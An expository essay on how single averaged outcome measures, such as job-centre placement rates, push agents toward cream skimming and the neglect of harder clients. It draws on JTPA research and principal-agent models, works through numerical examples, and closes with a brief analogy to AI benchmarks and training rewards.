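# How single averaged outcome measures distort the treatment of different clients

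## Principals, agents, clients and the averaged outcome measure

A ministry funds a job centre and judges it only by the share of its clients who are in work three months after they leave. This figure is easy to collect and understand, and it measures something people care about. One client lost a warehouse job last month and has two interviews next week. Another has been out of work for six years and has a bad back. If either finds a job, the centre's score rises by the same amount, though the warehouse worker may need an afternoon of help and the other client a year. Economists and students of public administration have long argued that such a score gives the centre a reason to spend its time on people like the warehouse worker, even when the ministry opened the centre for people like the other client. Pass rates for schools and survival rates for hospitals are the same kind of score.

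The standard terms come from economics. The ministry is the *principal*, which sets the goal and the measure. The job centre is the *agent*, which does the work and is judged by the measure. A *client* is anyone the agent serves, and clients are *heterogeneous* when they differ in starting position, in how much help changes their outcome, or in what that help costs. The centre's score is an *averaged outcome measure*. Each client in work counts as one and each client out of work as zero, and the score is the average of these values. The agent also has *discretion*, the freedom to choose whom to serve and how much to do for each. *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) divides a training centre's discretion into three choices: how many people to train, which people, and how much to spend on each. On a fixed budget, every extra client leaves less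 money for the rest.

A principal wants a measure because agents often have goals of their own. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) gives some examples. A local government may spread training thinly so that more voters get some, a private contractor wants profit, and a charity may favour a particular ethnic or religious group. Agents' goals can also be unselfish. Heckman and colleagues point out that caseworkers may prefer to serve the most disadvantaged of the people who qualify. If they do, a placement rate could shift effort away from the clients they would otherwise put first.

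### Outcome and impact

A client's *outcome* is what happens to that client after service, whatever caused it. The *impact* of the service is the client's outcome with the service minus the outcome the same client would have had without it. Heckman and colleagues write this with two potential outcomes for each person, Y¹ if the person takes part and Y⁰ if not:

impact = Y¹ − Y⁰

Suppose the warehouse worker would have found a job anyway. Then Y¹ and Y⁰ are both 1, and the centre's impact on that client is zero. If a year of training and medical advice gets the other client a job they could not otherwise have got, Y¹ is 1, Y⁰ is 0 and the impact is 1. The placement rate averages Y¹ alone, so both clients add the same amount to it. A client who goes to college on the centre's advice has no job at three months, so they count as a failure in the placement rate. The centre's short-run impact on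 that client is negative, but they may earn more for decades.

The two quantities can differ widely. For the main US job-training programme of the 1980s and 1990s, Heckman and colleagues cite evidence that most of the variation in participants' outcomes reflected differences in how they would have fared without the programme. Where that holds, a centre's average depends more on who its clients are than on what the centre does for them.

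### Why principals measure outcomes anyway

The ministry is paying for impact, but impact is hard to measure because nobody can observe Y⁰, the outcome a participant would have had without the programme. An evaluator has to estimate it from a comparison group of similar people who did not take part, ideally by assigning places at random. Barnow and Smith describe such experiments as the preferred method, but expensive and slow, and they note that the statistical alternatives are controversial. Heckman and colleagues say the process takes years and add that random assignment is politically contentious. Feedback that arrives years after the work does little to motivate or inform anyone. Recording who has a job, by contrast, becomes routine once the ministry has set up the data collection.

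Comparing each client's earnings before and after training overstates the effect of training, because average earnings among people who enter training programmes fall shortly before they enter. Economists call this Ashenfelter's dip. Some of the later rise would have come without any training, but the comparison counts all of it as the centre's effect. US officials used a measure of this kind for many years, and Heckman and colleagues describe the large impacts it appeared to show as highly misleading.

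Another option is for the ministry to drop the measure and write rules specifying which client gets which service, leaving the centre no discretion. But a good match depends on what the caseworker knows about the client, the local employers and which courses help, and much of this knowledge is not written down. Heckman and colleagues argue that a rulebook would need either "numbing levels of regulatory detail" or a false simplicity that would make the matches worse. Rewarding the centre for measured outcomes lets it keep using its knowledge, but the discretion this requires also allows it to favour some clients over others.

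Barnow and Smith observe that an agent paid a fixed price can spend the money on its own agenda, within the regulations. If the government instead reimburses costs, experience in health care suggests that the agent will use too many resources. So governments often settle for paying by short-term outcomes. There is a reasonable case for this, but Barnow and Smith warn that even an agent with no agenda of its own may then fail to pursue the government's goals.

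A principal may also want the number only for information, without tying money to it. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, distinguishes measurement meant to change what people do from measurement meant to inform, which works best if people behave as though nobody were measuring. The problem Austin raises is that the same number can be used for either purpose. A placement rate that the ministry collects to learn about local labour markets can also be used to set next year's budget, and staff who suspect this will act as though their budget depends on it. A promise to use the figures only for learning may therefore not remove the incentive.

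### Two centres with the same score

The invented figures below describe two centres. Each serves 100 clients, half recently unemployed and half long-term unemployed. The second column gives the number who would have found work without help.

| Clients | In work without help | In work at Centre A | In work at Centre B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 recently unemployed | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| 50 long-term unemployed | 5 | 5 | 15 |
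| All 100 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

Both centres report that 50 percent of their clients are in work. Centre A got jobs for ten recently unemployed people who would not otherwise have had them, but did not help the long-term unemployed find work. Centre B did the reverse. A centre that registered clients but gave them no help would still report 40 percent in work.

The total impact is also the same, at ten extra jobs in each centre, so even a ministry that measured average impact, at great expense, could not tell the two centres apart. Measuring impact would correct the fault of counting outcomes when the goal is impact, but not the separate fault of averaging over people who differ.

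Whether Centre A did anything wrong depends on what the ministry wanted. If the ministry wanted as many extra jobs as possible and did not care who got them, the centres did equally well. If it wanted to reach people who would struggle to find work, Centre A failed, and its score does not show this. Principals often want both. For example, the US job-training statute, as Barnow and Smith quote it, directed training to people "who can benefit from, and are most in need of" it.

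### How this differs from Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and fraud

Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The American methodologist Donald Campbell stated a related law in 1979, which *Holding Accountability to Account* (Rothstein, 2008) quotes in full. The more heavily decisions rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor."

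Soviet freight transport is a clear example of a quota making a measure less reliable. Planners set monthly quotas for the distance hauliers covered, reasonably assuming that lorries which travelled further delivered more goods. According to Rothstein, hauliers met the quotas by making unnecessary journeys and taking roundabout routes. As a result, distance became a poor guide to deliveries, though it had been a fair one before the quotas.

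Nothing like this has to happen at Centre A. Fifty of its 100 clients have real jobs, and the score means what it meant before the ministry began to reward it. But the average does not depend on which clients find work. One more recently unemployed person in a job offsets one fewer long-term unemployed person in a job, so the score can hold steady or rise while one group loses. The second half of Campbell's law, about distorted processes, is broad enough to cover this, but the usual reading of both laws is only a warning that the numbers will become unreliable. A ministry that audits its figures and finds them accurate may still have this problem.

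Nobody at Centre A has falsified a record. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) classifies the ways agents respond badly to a measure. Accounting manipulation changes the figures without affecting the organisation's work. Gaming raises the figures and harms the organisation. Marginal misallocation does some good, but less than the same effort would have done elsewhere. If the ministry's main concern was the long-term unemployed, Centre A has misallocated its effort, because the ten people it helped were not the ones who mattered most to the ministry. Misallocation needs a different remedy from fraud, since inspectors can catch a false placement record but will find nothing irregular in a caseworker who gives the warehouse worker an extra hour. The caseworker need not have a bad motive either. *Perversity in public service performance measurement*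 (2005), which draws on experience in the British public sector, sets out to explain why measurement has perverse effects even among people with the best of intentions.

### Early studies

Doubts about judging public services by numbers are older than either law. In 1938 Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon reviewed ways of scoring city services such as police, libraries and schools. By Rothstein's account, they concluded that nobody could tell whether one city's better results came from more effort and competence or from easier conditions, which is the same problem as telling impact from outcome.

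The best-known early fieldwork is Peter Blau's *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), which grew out of his dissertation. One of his cases was a state employment agency, similar to the job centre above. The agency at first rated its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they worked fast but not very effectively. Austin remarks of the case that earnest interviewing produces nothing of value if nobody contacts the employers.

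The agency then added seven indicators, including the number of referrals to jobs, the number of placements and the ratio of placements to interviews. It also barred supervisors from basing more than 40 percent of an employee's evaluation on statistics. Rothstein reports that Blau thought this combination had solved the problem, but Blau also recorded an exception. When a factory laid workers off temporarily, with automatic recall, interviewers pretended to refer them to the jobs they were going back to anyway, and counted the placements. The outcome was real, since the workers did return to work, but the interviewers had no impact on it. The pretence makes this practice close to fraud, but an interviewer could also have recorded a placement without having any impact by sincerely referring someone who was about to find work unaided.

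V. F. Ridgway's article "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements" followed in 1956 and classified measures by how they were constructed. In the accounting scholar Martin's summary, Ridgway's examples of single measures include employment interviewers who worked quickly but placed few people in jobs, and law-enforcement investigators with a quota of eight cases a month. Towards the end of the month, the investigators chose easy, quick cases and left some harder, more urgent ones waiting. This is perhaps the closest early parallel to the job centre, because the quota counted every case the same regardless of difficulty or urgency.

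Ridgway was also dissatisfied with using several measures at once, because each worker has to guess whether an improvement on one measure is worth a decline on another. A composite measure removes this guesswork by giving each component an explicit weight in advance and adding or averaging the results. It also reduces the temptation to neglect one area to improve another. Yet in Ridgway's example from the US Air Force, as Martin summarizes it, a composite measure led to tension, lower morale and antagonism between crews.

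An averaged outcome measure is like a composite measure whose components are people. It gives each client's outcome the same weight, and the ministry may never have noticed that it chose a weighting. Ridgway also saw that such choices carry a message even when nobody intends one. In a passage that Austin quotes, he wrote that staff will probably read even purely informational measures as "definitions of the important aspects of that job."

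### Benchmarks and rewards in AI

Averages of the same form appear in both the testing and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers and outside testers score models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks such as a thousand programming problems. The headline figure is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. When customers or investors compare developers by that figure, the developer is an agent in the sense above, and its clients are the model's users, whose tasks may closely resemble the benchmark or be nothing like it. In one common training method, the model attempts many tasks, and a program, a person or another model gives each attempt a numerical *reward*. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the kinds of attempts that received high rewards more likely, aiming for a high average reward over all the tasks. Here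 the developer is the principal, because it chooses the reward, and the model is the agent. Calling the model an agent means only that it does the work and that the reward shapes how it does it, not that it has wishes or intentions.

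## The argument that an average rewards neglect, premise by premise

Averaging outcomes does not by itself make anyone neglect a client. A job centre judged by its placement rate has a reason to neglect its harder clients if:

- clients differ in their chance of being in work after service, or in how much an hour of help raises that chance;
- the centre can predict these differences;
- it has discretion over whom to serve or how much to do for each;
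- its reward rises with the average;
- it cares enough about the reward to change what it does.

Calling the result a distortion requires a further premise, that the ministry wants something other than the highest average. Otherwise the centre is doing what the ministry asked. All six premises are plausible for a typical job centre, but each can fail. Even when they all hold, the size of the harm depends on who gains most from help, which none of the premises covers.

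### What caseworkers can predict

Eligibility rules narrow the differences between clients before a caseworker meets anyone. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) programme, the main US job-training programme of the 1980s and 1990s, was for people on welfare or with low family incomes. Heckman and colleagues point out that even its most employable trainees were relatively disadvantaged, so a centre that picked the best applicants was not spending public money on the middle class. Differences among poor clients can still be large. Cragg (1993), in *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor*, notes that a provider got the same credit for placing an accomplished student as for placing someone with limited reading or language skills.

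Staff seem to be much better at predicting a client's outcome than at predicting the service's impact on that client. Orr and Bell (2002), in *Screening (and creaming?) applicants to job training programs*, studied admissions to seven state-run programmes for US welfare recipients. Staff chose the most able applicants, and their choices partly reflected qualities missing from the researchers' data. Yet this selection had no systematic effect on the programmes' impacts or on the return on the money invested. Heckman and colleagues cite the study as evidence that caseworkers forecast outcomes reasonably well and impacts poorly. Clients may be no better at forecasting impacts. Heckman and colleagues also cite work showing that people cannot foresee most of the variation in how much college will raise their earnings.

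*What is the value added by caseworkers?* (Lechner and Smith, 2007) examines a different decision, which is the choice of service for each unemployed person in Switzerland. Using administrative data from 1998, Lechner and Smith found that caseworkers' choices produced roughly the same employment rate as random allocation. A statistical rule based on clients' recorded characteristics would have produced a substantially higher rate, even with limited places in each programme. All three methods were compared on the same clients, so a higher employment rate means a larger impact.

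The caseworkers did no better than chance, but they may have been pursuing some other aim, so this does not prove that they were unable to predict impacts. Better predictions alone changed little. In a Swiss experiment reported in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2007), a computer system predicted how each client would fare in each programme and suggested the best one, but caseworkers largely ignored the system.

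Caseworkers seem able to predict outcomes, which is all a centre needs to predict to raise its average. But if they cannot predict impacts, a centre with no measure would not have been giving its places to the people who gain most. Abolishing the measure might then change who gets help without producing more jobs. The evidence therefore supports the complaint that the measure is unfair better than the complaint that it is wasteful.

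### Discretion

A ministry can prevent caseworkers from choosing their clients. Some offices of the Austrian public employment service assign jobseekers to caseworkers by month of birth, so caseworkers there cannot choose the easier clients. Ziegler (2025), in *How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?*, uses this rule to compare caseworkers and finds that they still differ in their effect on outcomes. How a caseworker treats clients after they are assigned therefore makes a difference, and an assignment rule does not govern that treatment. The finding does not show that any caseworker neglected a client.

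Guaranteeing everyone a basic service also leaves a good deal of discretion. The Workforce Investment Act programme that replaced JTPA offered everybody job-market information and help with job search, but caseworkers still had some say over who got vocational training or intensive case management. Heckman and colleagues say that adding a very small universal service to their model would not change its basic results.

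### Whether the reward is strong enough

Many rewards do not rise steadily with the average. In the simplest scheme, a centre gets a bonus if, say, at least 60 percent of its former clients are in work, and nothing otherwise. A centre sure of reaching 75 percent gains nothing from one more placement, and neither does a centre stuck at 30 percent. But most centres are less certain of their results when they admit people, and each client likely to find work improves their chance of reaching 60 percent. Award rules under JTPA varied widely between states, but Heckman and colleagues report that no state's rules penalised a centre for raising average employment or wages. Many states also rewarded centres for serving particular groups.

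It is less obvious that the people doing the work care about the measure. Heckman and colleagues write that in most employment programmes around the world, the reward is informal praise and recognition. JTPA paid centres as much as 20 to 30 percent on top of their regular budgets, but they could not use the money for staff bonuses. Cragg cites a survey in which 30 percent of local training authorities wanted the awards to maintain their budgets, and 10 percent named public relations as a significant reason to do better than other authorities. Contractors had a more direct stake. About 78 percent of the authorities bought training through performance-based contracts, and more than three-quarters of those contracts made at least a quarter of the payment depend on results.

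How centres spent their award money further complicates the argument. In most cases they used it for people who were hard to serve, and clients served with it did not count towards a centre's next score. A manager who cared about those people might sensibly take easy clients one year to win award money for harder ones the next. Looking only at one year's regular intake would make this manager seem worse than they were.

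A reward may also make staff work harder for everyone, which could outweigh any loss from choosing easier clients. Cragg tested this with data from a national survey of young people, comparing US states with stronger and weaker JTPA incentives. The measures of strength included the share of the state budget set aside for awards and the number of standards a centre had to pass to win one. Where incentives were stronger, trainees had more work experience, which fits the claim that centres were choosing easier clients. But earnings also grew more there, and in Cragg's simulation the gain from stronger incentives exceeded the loss from selection.

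This is a serious challenge to anyone who infers from selection alone that a measure does net harm, but it is not decisive. The states had chosen their own incentives and may have differed in other ways that affected earnings. Growth in earnings is also an imperfect guide to impact because of Ashenfelter's dip. Cragg controls for work experience, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

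### What the principal wants

If a ministry wants as many people as possible in work, and the centre's clients and budget are fixed, the average may be a good measure. But Cragg notes that JTPA's stated goals were increases in employment and earnings and a reduction in welfare dependency, whereas its standards measured levels of employment and earnings after training. Heckman and colleagues observe that the law's tests of benefit and need also created a potential conflict between efficiency and equity.

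Even a principal who cares about the neediest might tolerate some selection. Dozens of other US employment programmes ran alongside JTPA, and Heckman and colleagues suggest that some may have been better suited to the people who were hardest to serve. They write that deciding whether selection is good or bad "requires more thought than the literature typically devotes to it." Such specialisation is a fair defence of selection only if the other programmes accepted the people JTPA turned away, which they may not have done if they too were judged by placement rates.

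### The Heckman, Heinrich and Smith model

The harm from judging a centre by its average depends on how clients' impacts relate to how they would have fared without help, and the model that Heckman and colleagues built makes this relationship explicit. With Y¹ and Y⁰ again standing for the outcomes with and without the service, and Δ for the impact, person *i* has

Y¹ᵢ = Y⁰ᵢ + Δᵢ

The measure M is the mean treated outcome of the people served, which splits into two parts:

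M = mean of Y¹ᵢ = mean of Y⁰ᵢ + mean of Δᵢ

A centre can therefore raise its score by having more impact or by serving people who would have done better anyway. In the basic version, the centre has a fixed budget. It values both its total impact over its clients' working lives, net of costs, and the reward, which depends on M.

Without the reward, the centre would choose the group of people for whom its budget produces the largest total impact. The reward leads it to also consider how each person will be doing shortly after training. This makes the centre less inclined to choose someone who wants a two-year vocational course, even if the course would greatly raise their earnings, and more inclined to choose someone who would find a well-paid job anyway and would only find it a week or two sooner with help.

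A stripped-down version shows how strong this pull is. Suppose the number of places is fixed, everyone costs the same to serve, and all impacts appear by the time the ministry takes its measurement. Let the centre value each extra job at 1 and each job that counts towards its score at *b*. Admitting person *i* is then worth

Δᵢ + b·Y¹ᵢ = (1 + b)·Δᵢ + b·Y⁰ᵢ

If *b* is zero, only the impact matters. As *b* grows, the centre gives more weight to Y⁰, the outcome a person would have had without its help. If *b* is very large, the centre ranks people by Y¹. Choosing people because they will raise the measure, rather than because they will benefit, is called *cream skimming*. Some writers use the term for choosing people who would have done well anyway (those with a high Y⁰). Heckman and colleagues define it by Y¹, because the centre is rewarded for a good outcome whether it comes from a good starting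 position or a large impact.

Suppose everyone gains equally from the service. Total impact is then the same whoever gets a place, so the centre can choose people solely to raise its score, and it takes those with the highest Y⁰. No jobs are lost, but every place goes to someone who needed it less than the people left out. The 2002 version of the work, by the same three economists, calls cream skimming "innocuous" in this case because all participants have the same impact. The 2011 version also says there is no loss of efficiency, but describes the effects on equity as "very unattractive". Both versions assume the same facts, so they differ only on what a principal should care about.

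Differences in timing can skew a centre's choice between clients even when the lifetime impacts are equal. Suppose two clients have the same prospects and the same total gain, but one benefits at once and the other a year later. If the ministry measures outcomes after a few months, the centre prefers the client who gains early. It would even accept a slightly smaller total gain to get an earlier one. Critics of programmes that push people into the first available job are concerned about this incentive.

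If impacts vary but are unrelated to Y⁰, a centre with no measure serves the people with the largest impacts first and continues until the money runs out. Once the reward is in place, the centre passes over some of these people for others with smaller impacts and better prospects. Total impact falls, and the people who get in were better off to begin with.

A positive correlation between impacts and untreated outcomes makes the measure less harmful. If the two rank people in exactly the same order, the centre does not change its behaviour, because the people who gain most also produce the best scores. Anyone who wants the worst-off served first will still be dissatisfied, since the centre was already passing them over before the measure was introduced. With a positive but imperfect correlation, Heckman and colleagues expect fairly small losses in both efficiency and equity.

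They expect larger losses on both if the correlation is negative. The people who gain most are then mostly those with poor prospects, and a centre without a measure would serve them. A centre with a measure can raise its score a great deal by replacing them with people it would otherwise have turned away, many of whom have high values of Y⁰. Ministries often set up job programmes because they believe the people furthest from work have the most to gain. If they are right, the correlation is negative. That is an empirical question, and for JTPA, Heckman and colleagues found few precise relationships between impacts and the characteristics that predict outcomes.

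All these results assume a centre that would maximise impact if it were not measured, and real centres may not. Suppose caseworkers prefer the clients with the worst prospects, and those clients gain least. A reward for good outcomes then leads the caseworkers to favour clients who gain more, which increases total impact, though a ministry that aimed to help the worst-off would still object.

A reward can reduce total impact even when every centre cares about impact and wants the money only to do more good. Suppose the prize is large and few centres win it. Many centres shift their effort towards the measure to have a chance. The winners spend the prize on more help the following year, but the losers have given up some impact and got nothing in return. If the losses exceed the winners' gains, the ministry ends up with less impact than before it offered the prize.

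### Whom to admit: a worked example

A job centre has 100 places and far more applicants. Type A applicants lost a job recently, and help raises their chance of being in work from 60 to 70 percent. Type B applicants have been out of work for years, and help raises their chance from 10 to 30 percent. If the centre fills its places with type A, it reports a placement rate of 70 percent, and 10 more people are in work than would have been without help. If it fills them with type B, it reports a rate of only 30 percent, but 20 more people are in work, twice as many.

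The invented figures below change only how much type A gains.

| Type A's chance without and with help | Score from serving A | Jobs added by serving A | Score from serving B | Jobs added by serving B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% to 70% | 70% | 10 | 30% | 20 |
| 60% to 80% | 80% | 20 | 30% | 20 |
| 60% to 85% | 85% | 25 | 30% | 20 |

A centre that wants a high score chooses type A in every row. In the top row, this adds 10 fewer jobs than choosing type B would. In the middle row, both choices add the same number, though a ministry that cares about the long-term unemployed will still mind. In the bottom row, choosing type A adds five more jobs. Because the centre behaves the same way in all three rows, evidence that it picks the clients with the best prospects is not enough to show that it is wasting money.

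The example also shows how much the centre has to care about the reward to choose type A. In the top row, type A is worth 10 + 70*b* to it and type B is worth 20 + 30*b*, so it switches to type A once *b* exceeds 0.25. Even a centre that cares mostly about impact can therefore switch. At the threshold, it values a job it really created four times as much as a job on its scoreboard, but type A's lead in score (40) is four times type B's lead in impact (10).

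Serving type B would give the better score only if help raised their chance above 70 percent, an impact of more than 60 points. Few services have an impact close to that. In general, serving the harder group gives the better score only when help adds more to their chances than to the other group's, and the difference is larger than the gap between the two groups' starting chances.

An average also gives the centre a reason to stay small. Suppose it has filled its 100 places with type A and then finds money to help 20 type B applicants as well. Six of the 20 would be in work afterwards, four of them because of the help, but the centre's score would fall from 70 percent to about 63 percent (76 out of 120). If the ministry counted placements instead, the figure would rise from 70 to 76. A count would still reward the centre for choosing type A when places are short, but it would not penalise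 the centre for helping extra people.

### When the caseload and budget are fixed

Now take away the choice of client. The ministry hands the centre a list of people, all of whom count towards the score, and a budget that it must spend on them. Adding up everyone on the list gives

sum of Y¹ᵢ = sum of Y⁰ᵢ + sum of Δᵢ

The centre cannot change the sum of Y⁰, because Y⁰ is each person's outcome without its help. It can therefore raise the sum of Y¹, and so the average, only by raising the sum of the impacts. With a fixed caseload and budget, the plan that gives the highest average outcome also gives the largest total short-run impact.

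This result is a problem for the general claim that averages distort. Counting outcomes instead of impacts does not distort how a centre divides its effort among people it must serve, although it looked like a serious fault when the centre could choose its clients. A centre trying to raise its average divides its effort as a ministry that wants extra jobs would tell it to. This holds only for impacts that appear before the ministry measures, so a centre could still steer a client away from college and into a poor job.

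A centre that maximises its average outcome may still give some clients nothing. Suppose an hour of a caseworker's time adds 5 points to a type A client's chance of work and 2 points to a type B client's. A hundred hours produce five extra jobs if spent on type A and two if spent on type B, so the centre should spend them on type A while those figures hold. In practice, further hours with the same client usually achieve less, so at some point the centre gains more by turning to type B. It should divide the budget so that the last pound spent on each client produces the same gain, a rule that also appears in Heckman and colleagues.

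The centre neglects type B here because the average weights all jobs equally. If the ministry values a job for type B more than two and a half times as much as a job for type A, an hour with type B is worth more to it, and the centre is spending its hours on the wrong people. If the ministry values the two jobs equally, it has no reason to object, although a type B client may well object.

Neglect can also arise because the agent bears the cost of helping. Suppose a private contractor runs the centre, keeps whatever it does not spend, and receives £1,000 for each client who finds work. An hour of help costs it £30. An hour spent on a type A client brings in £50 on average, which is 5 percent of £1,000, so the contractor makes £20. An hour spent on a type B client brings in £20 on average, so the contractor loses £10. The contractor will therefore give type B clients no help unless the fee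 for placing them exceeds £1,500, because 2 percent of £1,500 is £30.

The contractor and the budget-holding centre behave differently even with the same clients. The centre must spend its budget, so as its hours with type A become less productive, it turns to type B once another hour with type A would add less than 2 points. The contractor won't provide an hour that adds less than 3 points for any client, because that hour would cost more than it earns, so it never spends time on type B. If the ministry values a job for a type B client at £4,000, each hour with type B that the contractor declines to provide would have been worth £80 to the ministry.

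Raising the fee to £1,600 a job for every client would give the contractor a reason to help type B, because an hour with a type B client would then bring in £32. But the ministry would also pay the extra £600 for the 60 percent of type A clients who find work without help, which averages £360 for each type A client on the list. Raising the fee for type B alone, known as *differential payment*, avoids this expense if the ministry can identify who belongs to type B.

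### Several tasks and one number

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a more general account of how rewards divide an agent's attention among tasks that compete for the same time. Their example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills, but the school also wants curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which are harder to measure. Proponents of such pay expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the tests leave out. The model allows for both effects, since incentive pay affects how hard the agent works and which tasks the agent works on.

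In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent who finds an hour equally tiring on either of two tasks will divide time between them only when an extra hour earns the same on each. If only one task pays, the agent spends all the time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a principal who needs both tasks done, but can measure only one, may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. In their example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but not whether the builder was careful and gave good advice. If the work is worthless without that care, the best contract pays no bonus for finishing on time, even though punctuality is valuable.

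This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, up to that point, do not mind how they divide it, so they are willing to follow the principal's wishes. This seems reasonable for a conscientious caseworker on a salary. But under a fixed payment, a contractor that will not spend £30 unless it gets £30 back would treat types A and B equally only because it would have no reason to help either.

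The job centre fits this framework if we treat each type of client as a task. A fee of £1,500 for type B is then not always high enough. It is enough if the contractor can buy as many hours as it likes at £30. But if the contractor has only a few caseworkers and cannot hire more, an hour spent on type B is an hour not spent on type A, which would earn £50. The fee for type B must then reach £2,500 for an hour with either type to earn the same. The principal can also narrow the gap by paying less for type A. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the incentives on competing tasks.

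Baker's 1992 model is even closer to the job centre. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, Baker's agent knows which of several situations has arisen before acting, but the principal cannot tell which one it was. The agent is rewarded on a measure that tracks the principal's benefit imperfectly, and so works too hard in some situations and not hard enough in others. A caseworker is in much the same position, knowing whether the person at the desk is type A or type B while the ministry sees only a single percentage. Baker concludes that an employer whose accounts give the wrong weights to different contributions should weaken the incentive. By the same reasoning, a ministry that cannot correct its weights should attach less money to the score.

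A ministry may be better placed than Baker's employer or the homeowner with the builder. The homeowner has no figure for care and good advice, but the ministry usually has a record of whether each client found work, because it needed those records to calculate the average. If the records also show how long each person had been unemployed, the ministry can look at the two groups separately. If it still doesn't know how type B fared, that is because it chose to average the results, and it can reverse that choice far more easily than a school can learn to measure curiosity.

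## Choosing easier clients: cream skimming

A job centre that can turn people away can raise its placement rate simply by choosing clients with good job prospects. But a centre whose clients had good prospects was not necessarily cream skimming, because staff don't decide alone who takes part.

Heckman and Smith (2003), in *The Determinants of Participation in a Social Program*, which a journal published the following year, break the path into a programme into steps:

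P(takes part) = P(eligible) × P(aware) × P(applies) × P(accepted) × P(enrols)

Each probability after the first applies only to people who got through the previous step. Legislators decide who is eligible. Hearing about the programme depends on outreach, language and friends, and individuals decide whether to apply. Staff influence acceptance and enrolment, but an applicant may also find a job, fall ill or lose interest.

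Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for a programme, half of them high-school graduates and half dropouts. Forty percent of the graduates and 20 percent of the dropouts have heard of it, and half of those who have heard of it apply. The centre then has 100 graduates and 50 dropouts applying for 60 places. If it draws lots, it will admit about 40 graduates and 20 dropouts. Two-thirds of its trainees will be graduates, compared with half of the eligible population, even though the staff did not choose among the applicants. If the staff instead favoured dropouts and gave them 25 places, dropouts would still be under-represented. An outsider comparing trainees with eligible people would suspect the staff of cream skimming even though they had favoured dropouts.

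### How JTPA measured and rewarded its centres

Under the 1982 Act, about 620 local centres ran JTPA training, each with a monopoly in its area. Barnow and Smith estimate that under 5 percent of eligible people took part in any year, which left much room for selection.

*The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) describes the rules in force from 1987 to 1989. The federal Department of Labor measured a centre's adult programme by the share of leavers in work, the same share among welfare recipients, the average wage of those in work, and the cost per job. It also measured employment and earnings 13 weeks after people left. Centres' awards depended on averages over everyone who left during the year, and they received no fee per placement.

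To qualify for an award, a centre usually had to beat a numerical standard on every measure, or on a set of measures chosen by the state. Most states lowered the standards for centres with clients who were harder to serve or with weaker local economies. This reduced the advantage of choosing clients by recorded characteristics, such as schooling. Centres could still benefit from choosing clients by characteristics that caseworkers noticed but the forms left out.

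The average award in 1987 was 7 percent of a centre's training budget, and the largest was 57 percent. Heckman and colleagues say that centres could not use awards for staff bonuses. Courty and Marschke report that up to 30 percent of an award could go to staff pay, but they found little evidence that managers paid out that much. Mayors liked to cite awards as proof that they were fighting poverty, and managers wanted the professional recognition. If a centre missed its minimum standards two years running, the state had to replace the officials in charge. An individual caseworker had less at stake, because the award depended on the results of the whole centre.

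Only enrolled clients counted, and for JTPA's first decade centres could largely choose when to enrol someone. Barnow and Smith describe centres that helped people look for work without enrolling them. If a person found a job, the centre quickly enrolled them, recorded a placement and closed the case. These centres chose their official clients after seeing their outcomes, so they did not need to predict who would succeed. In 1992 the Department of Labor required centres to count anyone who had received a substantive service, including help with job search.

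### Comparing trainees with everyone eligible

Critics accused JTPA of creaming almost from the start. Tugend (1985), in *New Job-Training Report Says ‘Creaming’ Charges Not Valid*, reported a Department of Labor study that found the programme was serving substantially the same groups as its predecessor. This was weak evidence against creaming, since the earlier programme might have favoured easier clients too.

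A more detailed test, *Reality or Illusion* (Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, 1992), compared 9,109 disadvantaged adults who enrolled in training in Tennessee in 1987 with 1,335 eligible adults in a national household survey. High-school dropouts made up 36 percent of trainees and 73 percent of eligible people. The gap may be smaller, because an earlier study by the same researchers put the shares at 32 and 58 percent. People receiving disability benefits were also under-represented, at 4 percent of trainees and 12 percent of eligible people.

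The pattern did not fit a centre that cared only about its placement rate. Women were harder to place than men, but they made up about the same share of trainees as of eligible people. Mothers on welfare were even harder to place, yet they were more likely to enrol than otherwise similar people. The researchers also found no sign that centres were selecting on traits missing from the data, such as motivation.

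To estimate how much selection had raised the placement rate, the researchers simulated replacing the trainees with a random sample of eligible people. The rate fell from 69.4 to 56.7 percent. The published version, *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates* (Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, 1993), reported a smaller fall, from 71 to about 62 percent, and concluded that centres did cream, but less than some critics had claimed. Serving only dropouts would have reduced the rate by nearly a quarter.

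Even these estimates probably attribute too much to the centres' staff. In the 1992 version, more than a third of the fall arose because only 24 percent of trainees lived in cities, compared with 62 percent of eligible people. This gap largely reflected how training places were distributed between areas. The eligible population also included people with steady but poorly paid jobs and people who were not looking for work, and Barnow and Smith point out that neither group had much reason to apply. The simulation therefore compares JTPA with a programme that enrols eligible people at random, whether or not they apply, which no centre could have run.

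### Comparing strict and lenient states

One way to separate centres' choices from applicants' decisions is to compare enrolment in states with stronger and weaker incentives. If an award rule affects how centres behave but not who applies, any difference it makes to who gets in must come from the centres. *Performance Incentives in Government Subcontracting* (Cragg 1995), the working paper behind a 1997 article, makes this comparison for young people. The sample included 467 people who had entered JTPA or its predecessor, and the survey recorded detailed work histories. Federal and state officials did not have this information, so their adjustments could not remove the advantage of choosing experienced applicants.

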